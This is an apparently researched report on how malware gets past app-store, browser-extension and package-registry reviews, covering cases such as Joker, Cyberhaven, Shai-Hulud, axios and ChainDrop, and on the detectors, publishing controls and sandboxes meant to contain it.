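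The best-known malware to get past Google Play's review repeatedly is Joker, an Android family that Google calls Bread and has tracked since 2017. Joker apps look like wallpapers, messaging apps or photo editors, but they secretly sign users up for paid services charged to their phone bills. In January 2020 Google said it had removed about 1,700 of them before anyone had downloaded them. But in September 2019 Aleksejs Kuprins, a researcher at the Danish security company CSIS, had described 24 Joker apps with more than 472,000 installs in total, in a campaign that had been running since about June. He added that Google had been removing the apps during his investigation, though he had not contacted the company.

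Joker has lasted because its developers can lose most of their apps and still continue. Google described them as relying on volume, with as many as 23 different apps submitted in a single day. They also changed how they charged users. Early versions used premium text messages, and when Google restricted which apps could send texts, the developers moved to another form of phone billing. In August 2025, more than eight years after Google began tracking the family, the security company Zscaler reported 77 malicious apps on Google Play with over 19 million installs combined. About a quarter of those apps contained Joker.

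An advertising fraud known as Vapor reached more people. IAS, a company that measures online advertising, identified over 180 apps, and in March 2025 the security company Bitdefender raised the count to at least 331, with more than 60 million downloads. The apps posed as simple tools such as QR code scanners and health trackers but covered the screen with advertisements, and some tried to get users to enter passwords and card details. Bitdefender found that the older apps were harmless when first published and became malicious through later versions, starting in about the third quarter of 2024. Those versions had been available for up to about eight months, and 15 of the apps were still on Google Play when Bitdefender finished its research.

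Vapor is stronger evidence against review than the 2013 test app, because Google could have inspected each new version. If a store checks updates less thoroughly than new apps, it makes it easier to add malicious code after the first approval. Apple's review times in 2016, 6 minutes for an update and 13 for a new app, suggest that it did this. Updates are often small, so spending less time on them is sensible if the software reliably picks out the ones that matter.

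### Fraud that needs no forbidden access

In April 2026 thieves used a fake cryptocurrency wallet in the Mac App Store to steal at least $9.5 million from more than 50 people, according to figures from the news site CoinDesk cited in Macworld's *Use Apple's App Store at your own risk* (2026). The app was called Ledger Live, formerly the name of a genuine wallet app. It asked users for their recovery phrase, a list of words that lets anyone reconstruct a wallet's keys, and the thieves emptied the wallets of those who entered it.

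ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency, reported that the three largest losses were $3.2 million, $2.1 million and $2 million. Together they made up about three quarters of the total. A musician posted that he had lost his retirement fund, 5.9 bitcoin, in an instant. The app was in the store for about two weeks and was reportedly taking money throughout the second week. On that timeline, Apple could have prevented all the reported thefts by removing the app a week earlier.

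Human reviewers are supposed to catch this kind of fraud. The app imitated a known product and came from a developer who was not Ledger, and Apple has both a similarity check and people who compare an app with its description. The request for the phrase was another clue, because Ledger tells customers to enter it only on the company's hardware device, which keeps a wallet's keys off the computer. A reviewer who knew that would have had good reason to reject the app, but that is a lot to expect of someone with 70 other submissions to review that day.

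The same week, Apple removed Freecash, a less clear-cut case. Its advertisements offered to pay people for scrolling through TikTok, while the app collected data about users, in some cases including their religion and sexual orientation, and its makers sold that data. *Wired* had reported in January that its marketing was deceptive. Apple acted in April, shortly after the news site TechCrunch got in touch. The makers denied deceiving anyone. In their defence, they argued that their apps must comply with the stores' policies because they were live and regularly passed review, though a review takes only a few minutes.

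A sandbox would not have stopped the wallet theft. Apple requires Mac App Store apps to run in one, so the fake wallet was presumably sandboxed already. That would have kept it away from the genuine wallet's files, but the theft required only a box for the user to type in and an internet connection. Typing into an app's own window doesn't trigger a permission prompt, and a wallet has an obvious reason to go online, since it has to look up balances and send payments.

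A more specific rule would have problems too. Wallets generally take the words of a recovery phrase from a public list of 2,048, so an operating system could in principle recognise when someone types one and warn them. But some genuine wallet apps also ask for the phrase when a customer moves to a new computer, and the warning would appear there too. Apple acknowledges this limit, saying that its on-device protections "aren't engineered to protect against choices a user might be tricked into making". Once the thieves had the phrase, they could move the money from their own computer, where the victim's sandbox had no effect.

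## Why do vetted browser extensions turn harmful later?

Unlike the fake wallet, which was fraudulent from its first day in the store, many of the most damaging browser extensions worked as advertised for years before an ordinary update made them harmful. An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or saving pages. People tend to install one, forget about it, and leave it running with access to nearly everything they do online.

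### Admission and automatic updates

Google runs the Chrome Web Store, the main marketplace for Chrome extensions. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, every submission goes through the same review system, regardless of how long the developer has been publishing or how many people use the extension. According to *Check on your review status*, software checks all submissions, including new versions, and people check some of them, especially those that request sensitive permissions. Submissions also get a closer look if the developer or extension is new, or if the code has changed significantly. Reviewers must verify that the extension needs each permission it requests, and Google bans code that a developer has deliberately made hard to read. Most reviews take a few days.

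Mozilla, which makes Firefox, does more of its human review after publication. Software checks each new version, Mozilla signs it, and most versions go live before a person has read them. Reviewers can examine any version later. However, Mozilla's staff review every version of a small set of "Recommended" extensions before release.

Neither arrangement stopped GhostPoster, a group of 17 extensions that posed as translators, ad blockers and video downloaders. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that they got into the Chrome, Firefox and Edge stores, and that some had been active since 2020.

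Browsers update extensions automatically after a user installs them. Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle* explains that Chrome checks for updates at startup and every few hours, and installs them when the extension is idle. WonderProxy, a company that publishes its own extension, found an interval between update checks of 5 hours in Chrome's source code and 24 hours in Mozilla's documentation, and noted that ordinary users have little control over either. Automatic updates can therefore deliver harmful versions as quickly as security fixes.

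Removal can be much slower. For a serious violation that falls short of malware, Google removes the extension from the store but leaves installed copies running. If the developer hasn't fixed the problem after several weeks, Chrome disables those copies and tells the users, who can turn them back on. Chrome disables every copy immediately, with no option to re-enable it, only for malware and other extreme violations.

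### What an extension is allowed to do

An extension's manifest lists two main kinds of permissions. Some cover browser features, such as downloads or cookies. Others, called host permissions, cover the websites that the extension may read and alter, from a single site to all of them. If an extension requests access to all sites, Chrome warns the user at installation that it can "read and change all your data on all websites".

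Chrome also divides each extension into parts, which is called privilege separation. Content scripts run inside web pages and have few permissions of their own. A background program holds the stronger permissions and exchanges messages with the scripts. If a hostile web page takes over a content script, the page doesn't automatically gain the extension's stronger permissions. This protects a legitimate extension from a malicious website, but it doesn't protect users from a dishonest publisher, who writes both parts.

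Manifest V3, the current version of Chrome's extension rules, requires the submitted package to contain all of the extension's program code. Under the previous version, an extension could load code from its publisher's server after review, so it could run code that reviewers had never seen. The new rule limits how much an extension can change after review but doesn't prevent changes entirely, because extensions may still download data, including settings that determine what the reviewed code does.

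Some publishers break the rule. After an update in February 2026, QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching by image, began contacting an outside server every five minutes for code to run. Security researcher John Tuckner said the malicious code "never appears in the extension's source files" (The Hacker News, 2026). A reviewer reading the package would have found only a harmless-looking function.

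### How an extension can take a login session

Suppose the imaginary notes company also offers an extension that saves any web page as a note. It has to work on whatever page Ana is reading, so it requests access to all websites, and a reviewer would have good reason to approve that access.

Ana logs in to a shop with her password and a code from her phone. The shop's server gives her browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request so she doesn't have to log in again for each page. The shop generally treats anyone who sends that string as Ana. The session is a form of ambient authority because requests succeed based on the browser they come from.

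Then the extension gets a new owner, and a dishonest update arrives. The extension can read Ana's order history just as it reads an article she wants to save. If it also has permission to use cookies, it can copy the session cookie and send it to the company's server, which it already contacts to store her notes. Someone with access to that server can then use her account from another computer until the session expires. Her phone code doesn't prevent this, because she has already entered it.

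The extension has stayed inside its sandbox and used only the access Ana granted. It has not opened a file on her computer or interfered with another program. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) similarly describes how an extension with permission to observe web requests can read a password as the browser submits it, even though the browser prevents extensions from directly reading each other's data.

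### Cyberhaven, December 2024

Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that helps companies prevent data leaks. On December 24, 2024, an employee responded to a phishing email and authorised an outside application on a genuine Google page. Cyberhaven (2024) says in its preliminary analysis that the employee had multi-factor authentication enabled but received no prompt. The attacker never obtained the employee's Google password, but the authorisation was enough to upload a new version of the extension, which the Chrome Web Store reviewed and approved.

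The times below come from *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024), a statement by the company's chief executive.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25, 01:32 | The malicious code becomes active |
| December 25, 23:54 | Cyberhaven's security team detects it |
| Within the next 60 minutes | The team removes the malicious package |
| December 26, 02:50 | The malicious code stops being active |
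| December 26, 10:09 | Cyberhaven notifies affected customers |

The code was active for just over 25 hours, and no one at Cyberhaven noticed it for more than 22 of them. Deleting the package did not end the attack immediately, presumably because browsers with the bad version needed time to receive a clean one.

The attacker had copied a clean version of the extension, altered one file and added another. The new code downloaded settings that specified which website to target, which was Facebook on the machines Cyberhaven examined. When a logged-in user visited the site, the extension sent the attacker the user's access token, cookies and details of any advertising accounts.

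LayerX (2024), a browser security company, put the Cyberhaven extension's user base at over 400,000 and presumed all of them were affected. That figure is better read as an upper limit, since Ting says only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received the malicious version. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) reported that the same campaign had compromised at least 36 extensions with about 2.6 million users in total.

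### ShadyPanda and the cases of 2026

Cyberhaven's attacker had to steal access to a trusted extension, but the group that the security company Koi Security named ShadyPanda built up its own. Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* reports that Koi linked the group to 145 extensions, 20 for Chrome and 125 for Edge, going back to 2018. The first harmful activity Koi found was in 2023, when some of the extensions began claiming commissions on users' online purchases.

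Five extensions, including a cache cleaner called Clean Master, had operated normally since 2018. In mid-2024 an update made them download and run new code every hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that the extensions had 300,000 users and sent their browsing histories to ShadyPanda. Koi published its findings in December 2025, about a year and a half after the update.

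Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) attributes 4 million of those users to five other extensions from the same publisher, all on Edge, including 3 million to WeTab. Those extensions were still collecting data on December 1, 2025, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Microsoft later told Tom's Guide (*Over 4 million users hit with spyware*) that it had removed all the extensions identified as malicious from the Edge store.

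The largest comparable case reported in 2026 appears to be ModHeader, a tool with about 1.6 million installations on Chrome and Edge that web developers use to change the technical headers browsers and websites exchange. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Stripe OLT found a hidden component in version 7.0.18 that could record the domains a user visited and upload them daily. Collection was off by default, so the finding is evidence that the extension could spy on users rather than that it had done so. The extension also displayed advertisements.

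A bigger group of extensions came to light in October 2026. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) identified 319 extensions, with an estimated 13.4 million installs over a decade, that routed people's searches through the operators' servers to earn referral payments. *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users* (Arntz, 2026) adds that most were unlisted, so people reached them through advertisements and direct links instead of by searching the store. Arntz describes them as tools that operators promoted with misleading ads, not as trusted extensions that later changed, so they are mainly evidence about how extensions are first admitted to the store.

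### How much harmful software the store holds

*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) described the effectiveness of the Chrome Web Store's vetting as unexplored. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Hsu, Tran and Fass used records of the store from July 2020 to February 2023 to count extensions that Google had removed as malware or for policy violations, along with extensions that had known vulnerabilities. Together, these had about 346 million users, 280 million of whom had extensions containing malware. The malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days.

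The user figure counts a person twice if they had two of the extensions. The malware count includes only what Google eventually caught, so it isn't enough to calculate what share of malicious extensions the review catches.

A newer study examined the network traffic that extensions generate instead of relying on Google's verdicts. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* reports that researchers found 287 extensions transmitting browsing history or search results, and that the extensions they flagged had more than 37 million downloads. This method can catch harm that is invisible in the code, but it also flags extensions that are merely careless, such as those that exposed data to unsecured networks. The two studies define harm so differently that the drop from 346 million to 37 million does not show whether the store has become safer.

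### Would the proposed remedies work?

Google's policy is already to review every update, but the Cyberhaven update passed. Google looks harder at significant code changes, but a harmful change can be very small. SecurityWeek (2026) describes an extension that returned to the Chrome Web Store after earlier malicious behaviour. A clean version appeared in late July 2026, followed about two weeks later by one with 21 added lines that opened an affiliate link whenever the extension updated. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have had only those 21 lines to read, so comparing versions seems a better use of time than reading each package afresh. It would be much less effective against code that an extension loads from a server later.

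Reviewers' time is also scarce. In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (2026) acknowledged that a surge in submissions had lengthened reviews. Bay announced a default limit of two extensions per publisher, with a higher limit for publishers whose extensions are popular and of good quality. Google could also scrutinize updates more closely when they will reach a million people, in line with Dekker and Hogben's advice on popular apps.

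When an update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user consents again, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. But Oliver Dunk of Google's Chrome team explained in Lobanov's 2025 forum thread, *Extension new permissions*, that no prompt appears if the user has already consented to a broader permission. An extension with access to every website can therefore start misusing that access without triggering a prompt. ModHeader's broad permissions were normal for its function, as Cyber Security News points out in *Chrome Extension Used by 1.6 Million Users Silently Adds Data Exfiltration Capabilities* (2026). Renewed consent protects people mainly when an extension starts with narrow access, and only if they understand the prompt.

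QuickLens's developer offered the extension for sale two days after publishing it in October 2025. The listed owner changed on February 1, 2026, and the malicious update followed 16 days later. Notice of a sale would have given its 7,000 users some warning. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) describes another case, a group of 19 extensions that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. The attackers had bought five of them from their original developers and added the malicious code by update, according to Sakis.Tech's *19 Chrome- und Edge-Erweiterungen mit Malware verseucht* (2026). One of the five had about 80,000 installations.

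Stores could do much more about extension sales. Microsoft asks both parties to confirm the transfer of an Edge extension, which takes about three weeks, but doesn't mention notifying users in its instructions. The previous owner's name stays on the listing until the new owner publishes an update, so the first visible sign of a sale could come with the same update that adds harmful code. A stronger rule would treat the buyer as a new publisher and require a new review and new consent from each user.

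Even that rule would have missed Cyberhaven, which involved no sale, and ShadyPanda, where the extensions kept the same publisher throughout. Sale dates can also be misleading. "Save Image as Type", an extension with over a million users, officially changed owners in November 2025, according to longform.social. Particle.news' *Google Pulls Popular Chrome Extension Over Stealth Affiliate-Fraud Scheme* dates its first malicious version to late 2024, about a year earlier. A private sale may also leave the listing unchanged, so a tool that alerts users when an extension's listed owner changes can miss it, as Chipp.in notes.

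Employers have stronger options because they can control their staff's browsers. An allowlist permits only extensions that the employer has approved, which would keep out most of the search hijackers. An allowlist that approved Cyberhaven's extension by name would still have let in the malicious update, which had the same name and came from the same store. Chrome lets employers prevent this by pinning an extension to one version or hosting their own copy, but staff then go without each update's security fixes until someone tests and releases it.

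Chrome also lets employers block extensions from accessing chosen websites, such as the payroll system, regardless of the extensions' permissions. Chrome enforces this limit at runtime, so it would protect sessions on those sites even after a trusted extension turned malicious.

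## Can package registries scan what anyone may publish?

Browser stores check an extension before listing it, however briefly. Registries of reusable code have mostly published first and scanned afterwards. The npm registry, which GitHub runs, distributes packages for the JavaScript programming language, and the Python Package Index, or PyPI, does the same for Python. Anyone with an account can upload a package, and programmers expect to be able to install it almost at once. npm alone hosts over 3.57 million packages, with about 7 billion downloads a week, according to Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*

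PyPI has no review staff comparable to Apple's 500 reviewers. In 2022 a non-profit foundation governed it and a handful of volunteers ran it. Outside security companies and researchers did much of the malware detection by scanning new releases and reporting what they found. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) describes this as an exchange in which the companies get publicity and the volunteers avoid the tedious work of sorting through false alarms.

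### Dependencies and install scripts

Suppose the notes company's programmers add a package that formats dates. That package uses other packages, which use still others. These indirectly included packages are called transitive dependencies. Installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 packages written by other people. The programmers chose only the date package and have probably never looked at the rest.

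A package can also contain an install script, a command that runs during installation, for example to compile part of the package for a particular computer. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts automatically with the full privileges of the user's account, before the user had used any of the package's code. Python packages can also run code during installation, through a setup file.

Only 2.2% of npm packages declare an install script, but 81.6% of the malicious versions that Guo and colleagues collected had one. An install script is therefore a useful clue but a poor test on its own, because 2.2% of npm is about 79,000 packages.

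### Why PyPI wanted almost no false alarms

Vu and colleagues interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and one academic researcher, then tested three detectors. One was PyPI's own malware checks, a 2020 pilot whose alerts the administrators had stopped using. The others were Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor and Bandit4Mal, a modified Python code checker. All three look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The researchers tested them on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. The table gives the share of each group that set off at least one alert.

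| Packages and files scanned | PyPI checks | OSS Detect Backdoor | Bandit4Mal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, setup file only | 58.9% | 50.6% | 66.7% |
| Popular, setup file only | 33.2% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| Random, setup file only | 14.9% | 33.1% | 70.2% |
| Malicious, all Python files | 85.7% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| Popular, all Python files | 94.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Random, all Python files | 67.8% | 77.2% | 84.6% |

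When they scanned every file, all three detectors flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Popular packages contain far more code, so they have more chances to match a rule. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package didn't solve the problem. No malicious setup file set off more than three of PyPI's alerts, so requiring four or more would have missed them all.

The interviews show why these rates were unusable. Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 releases and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute each, so reviewing the real malware already took all of that time. Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 14.9%, would add about 3,000 false alarms a week.

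The administrators wanted a false-positive rate of at most 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks, for a scan that runs after publication, and an even lower rate for a scan that blocks releases. They considered 0.01%, or two false alarms a week, too high because the volunteers had no time to spare and did not want to review alerts in the middle of the night.

In return, they were willing to miss a lot of malware. They believed that a skilled attacker could always get past automated checks, and mainly wanted to remove the crude attacks that arrived steadily. Many malicious packages were downloaded almost entirely by automated systems that copy the whole registry.

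### Newer detectors

Detectors have since improved a great deal. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial of a detector, tuned to a 0.1% false-positive rate, on 91,949 PyPI packages. On an average day it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2 false alarms. At a minute per alert, reviewing them would take about half an hour a week, which is more than the volunteers offered but easy for a paid employee. The trial could not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the detector missed.

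Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools for detecting malicious npm packages on the same 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. IntelGuard, the best overall, uses a language model to compare a package's code with known malware, drawing on more than 8,000 threat reports. It caught 93.8% of the malicious versions and wrongly flagged 108 harmless packages, or 1.5%. SocketAI, which used the same model without the reports, caught only 44.4%. The test may somewhat overstate IntelGuard's performance, since all the malware in it had already been reported.

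The tools with the fewest false alarms came closer to what PyPI's administrators wanted. One version of SAP, a classifier trained on 102 packages, wrongly flagged about 5 of the 7,288 and caught 66% of the malware. But its detection rate fell from 87% on malware from 2021 to 39% on malware from 2023, because attackers had moved to shorter, plainer code that looked like the code in ordinary packages.

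About 80% of the malicious versions used no evasion technique, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the lack of a compulsory scan before publication. If they are right, a registry that introduces such a scan should expect lower detection rates than these, because attackers would then have a reason to evade it.

### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that spreads by copying itself. Ampcus Cyber's *500+ npm Packages Poisoned in Shai-Hulud Worm Attack* dates the first infected packages to 17:58 UTC on September 14, 2025. After an attacker gained access to one developer's account, the worm searched infected computers for passwords and other credentials, including the tokens developers use to publish on npm. According to Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, the worm then logged in to npm as the victim, added itself to the victim's other packages and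 published new versions. Any developer who installed one of these versions could spread the worm in the same way.

The worm also posted the stolen secrets in a public GitHub repository under the victim's name. New infections came in bursts until September 16, and the total passed 500 packages. The security company Socket discovered the worm, and npm removed the infected packages.

A second version appeared in November, shortly before npm was due to revoke an older type of publishing token on December 9. BeyondMachines reports that it began on November 21. The security company Aikido flagged it at about 03:16 UTC on November 24, as it spread through a group of 37 related packages, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*. Each infection could now spread to up to 100 more packages, five times as many as in September. Datadog Security Labs'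 *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages with over 20 million weekly downloads.

The number of exposed secrets is much less certain. *Shai-Hulud 2.0*, an anonymous blog post, reports more than 25,000 malicious GitHub repositories across about 350 accounts. A repository might hold dozens of working credentials or none, so the repository count measures the worm's activity better than the damage.

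### axios, March 2026

Axios, a package for sending web requests, is one of the most widely used on npm, with over 100 million downloads a week. According to SOCRadar, attackers used a fake company identity and a staged technical problem to get its maintainer to install malware, then published two poisoned versions from his npm account. The malicious code was in another package that these versions pulled in, not in axios itself. That package's install script gave the attackers remote control of the computer it ran on.

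| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 05:57 | The attackers publish a harmless version of the second package |
| March 30, 23:59 | They publish a malicious version of it |
| March 31, about 00:05 | Socket's scanner flags that version |
| 00:21 | The first poisoned version of axios appears |
| 01:00 | A second appears, for users of an older branch |
| 01:50 | Elastic Security Labs reports the attack |
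| 03:25 to 03:29 | npm removes both versions |

The times are from SOCRadar, Tafani-Dereeper (2026) and ThreatBlock's *Axios npm Package Compromised*, except Socket's, which is inferred from the six-minute detection reported in Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome*. A scanner therefore detected the malware about 15 minutes before any axios user could receive it, but nothing connected that finding to npm's decision to publish. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the first confirmed infection at 89 seconds after publication. A scan that starts after publication and needs a person to confirm the result is unlikely to be that fast.

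### npm's scan before publication

npm was already scanning every package version, but only after publishing it. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* quotes an April 2026 post in which GitHub wrote that hundreds of new packages contained malicious code every day and that a person confirmed each detection before the company acted. Even a 1% false-positive rate, GitHub added, would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. IntelGuard's rate in the benchmark was 1.5%, though popular packages like those in the test tend to set off more false alarms than typical ones.

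In July 2026, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* announced that npm would scan each package before anyone could install it. The scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. Developers of legitimate software that resembles malware, such as security testing tools, have to declare this and explain the software's purpose.

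OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but argues that five minutes is too short for human confirmation, so GitHub must have automated the blocking it considered too risky in April. That doesn't quite follow, since npm can release clean packages quickly and hold doubtful ones longer. A better complaint is that GitHub gave no detection rate or false-positive rate for the scan.

Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports an early failure of the new scan, which let through four packages in September with a payload identical to one from a Shai-Hulud wave in May. Exact copies of known malware are the only case that a scanner can recognise without error, so the impossibility proofs don't explain this failure.

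### ChainDrop, August 2026

The attack with the widest reach since axios came a week after GitHub's announcement, which had given no start date for the scan. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours on August 4. Fewer packages were infected than in November, but three of the August packages had about 450 million weekly downloads combined, more than 20 times the November total.

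The attackers had taken over the GitHub account of a developer who maintained several very popular packages. An infected version of the first of these, keyv, appeared at 09:35 UTC. Someone raised a public alarm at 10:17, and npm began removing versions at 10:39 and withdrew the infected keyv at around 11:15. By then the worm had used credentials from earlier victims to spread into packages from many other organisations. Two infected versions were still available that evening.

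### What a verified publisher and a signed build prove

The registries have tried to make stolen accounts less useful to attackers. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023 and has required two-factor authentication since January 2024, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a named automated build process that uses a short-lived credential, so the developer doesn't have to keep a permanent token that a worm could steal. The build process can also attach provenance, a signed record of the source code and process that produced the package.

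The axios release before the attack had used trusted publishing. Datadog Security Labs found that the attackers instead published from the stolen account, which npm still allowed. The malicious release's missing provenance was a clear warning sign, but only people who checked for provenance would have seen it.

There was no such sign in ChainDrop. The attackers put their code in the project's source repository, and the project's normal build process published it with valid provenance. The provenance record accurately named the attackers' change as the source. Provenance shows which code went into a build, but it cannot show that the maintainer approved the code or that it is safe.

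Authentication also doesn't help when the maintainer is the attacker. In 2018, a new maintainer took over event-stream, a JavaScript package with nearly two million weekly downloads, and added code that stole from Bitcoin wallets. The code went unnoticed for nearly two months.

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an opt-in setting that holds each release until a maintainer approves it using a second login factor. This requirement could have stopped ChainDrop's first releases if the attackers controlled only the GitHub account. Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) reports that npm has also begun retiring publishing tokens that bypass two-factor authentication.

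### Would a seven-day wait have helped?

Users can protect themselves from a bad release by waiting to install new versions. pnpm, an alternative to npm's installation program, has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. npm has offered a waiting period since February but leaves it off by default. GitHub reports that Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July, except for security fixes, which it proposes at once.

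A wait works if somebody detects and removes the malware before the wait ends. The table applies a seven-day wait to the attacks above and to MALFEX, a campaign of eight malicious npm packages. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) traces the campaign back to August 2023.

| Attack | Time from first malicious release to detection | Avoided by a seven-day wait? |
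|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Nearly two months | No |
| MALFEX, 2023–2026 | Up to three years | Not for the earliest packages |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | About two days | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Up to about three days | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | An hour and a half to the first report | Yes |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | About 45 minutes to the public alarm | Mostly |

A seven-day wait would have avoided four of the six, except for any ChainDrop packages that npm was slow to remove. A 24-hour wait would clearly have avoided only axios and ChainDrop.

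Four out of six probably overstates how well the wait works against malware in general. Worms attract attention because they publish hundreds of packages in a few hours, while quiet malware may go undetected for years and never appear in a list like this one. But the wait works best against the attacks with the most potential victims. MALFEX had 40,000 downloads in three years, while keyv has over 150 million a week.

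Even if everyone waited to install new versions, malware could still be found during the wait, because security companies download and examine every new release. In the axios case, Socket's scanner flagged the malicious package before the first poisoned version of axios existed, and Elastic's report also came from automated monitoring. The first victim installed the poisoned version 89 seconds after its release, but that did not speed up detection.

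The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss and that people notice only in real use, as with event-stream. In such cases, waiting might just postpone the discovery. Waiting also helps only if the registry acts on reports, and OpenSourceMalware says npm still hosts thousands of packages that credible researchers have reported as malicious.

### Limiting a package that is already installed

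A package normally runs with all the authority of the program that imports it, which is another case of ambient authority. If the notes company uses its date formatter on a server, the formatter can read every customer's notes and the database password, and send both to a stranger. A malicious phone app that gets past review still runs in a sandbox, but JavaScript and Python put no boundary between a package and the program around it, so the package is contained only if someone has confined the whole program.

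The most widespread restriction applies only to installation. Version 12 of npm's installer, released on July 8, 2026, doesn't run a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them. pnpm had made a similar change in January 2025. According to SANS, a security training organisation, companies were protected from the axios attack if they blocked install scripts or had locked axios to an earlier version. ChainDrop still spread through install scripts four weeks after npm 12 came out, presumably because many developers and automated build systems had not upgraded.

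Attackers can also do without install scripts. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) describes a worm that hit npm and PyPI together in September 2026 and activated only when someone ran the package's code normally. It stole credentials for cloud services, registries and source code, according to *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026). Almost a fifth of the malware in Guo and colleagues' collection had no install script either, and that share will probably grow as npm 12 spreads.

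Some JavaScript runtimes, the programs that execute the code, can limit what code does after installation. Deno blocks access to files, the network and environment variables unless the user grants it when starting a program. Node, which is much more widely used, has had a similar but optional permission model since 2023. Its documentation compares the model to a seat belt for trusted code and warns that it offers no guarantees against malicious code. In both runtimes, permissions apply to the whole program, so if the notes server can read notes and use the network, the date formatter can too.

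Isolating each package addresses this directly. LavaMoat, a tool that the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses, runs each JavaScript package in its own compartment, with a list of the functions the package may use. The date formatter would get no network access, and an update that needed it would fail unless the list changed. That protects users only if somebody questions the change, because LavaMoat can generate the list from the package's code, including any malicious code.

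Few projects go this far. Java had permissions for separate pieces of code from early on. Its developers deprecated the feature in 2021, partly because programmers rarely used it on servers, and permanently disabled it in 2025. With hundreds of dependencies, the notes company would have to write or check a policy for each one and recheck it after updates.

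## How do operating system sandboxes contain malware, and where have they failed?

Android and iOS put every app in a sandbox, so a phone app, unlike a JavaScript package, starts with access to little more than its own files. Whether a Mac app is sandboxed depends mostly on where the user got it.

### The sandboxes on Android, iOS and macOS

All three systems rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must send a request to the kernel to open files or use the network, and the kernel can deny it.

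Android's sandbox uses the Linux feature that keeps users' files separate on a shared computer. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android assigns each app its own user ID and runs it in a separate process. The kernel then stops a notes app from accessing a banking app's files, just as it would stop one person from accessing another's.

User IDs alone leave gaps because a careless app can open its own files to others, and a program that gains administrator rights, known as root, can ignore the restrictions. Since version 4.3, Android has therefore also used SELinux, a set of central kernel rules that apps cannot change and that bind even root. According to the Android Open Source Project, these rules separated apps from the system in Android 5.0, but all third-party apps ran under the same rules, so mainly user IDs kept one app out of another. *Security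 Enhanced (SE) Android*, the paper that brought SELinux to Android, showed that SELinux could confine several real exploits that would otherwise have given attackers root.

Android permissions cover data and devices that apps share, such as contacts and the microphone. The developer lists them in the manifest, and the app has to ask the user for sensitive ones on first use. Android doesn't check whether the app needs them.

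On iOS, each app keeps its files in a private directory called a container. The signed app includes declarations, called entitlements, that give it particular capabilities. The user still has to consent before the app can read contacts or photos.

macOS has containers and entitlements too, but developers can leave the sandbox out if they distribute an app outside Apple's store. Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019), in *State of the Sandbox*, count roughly 50 documented entitlements related to the Mac sandbox. One of them gives an app only the files that the user picks, in a dialog that macOS runs outside the app. Without a sandbox, an app has nearly all of the user's own access. The main exception is private data such as contacts, for which even an unsandboxed app has needed the user's consent since macOS Mojave in 2018.

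### One request for Ana's contacts

Suppose the notes app on Ana's Android phone lets her share a notebook with a friend, and she has already answered the permission prompt.

1. The app calls Android's function for reading contacts. It can't open the contacts database itself, so the call becomes a message to a system program that manages contacts.
2. The kernel delivers the message together with the app's user ID, which the app cannot forge.
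3. The contacts program checks whether that user ID has permission to read contacts. If not, the app gets an error.
4. If so, the contacts program opens the database. The kernel checks that the contacts program may read that file.
5. The entries travel back through the kernel to the notes app.

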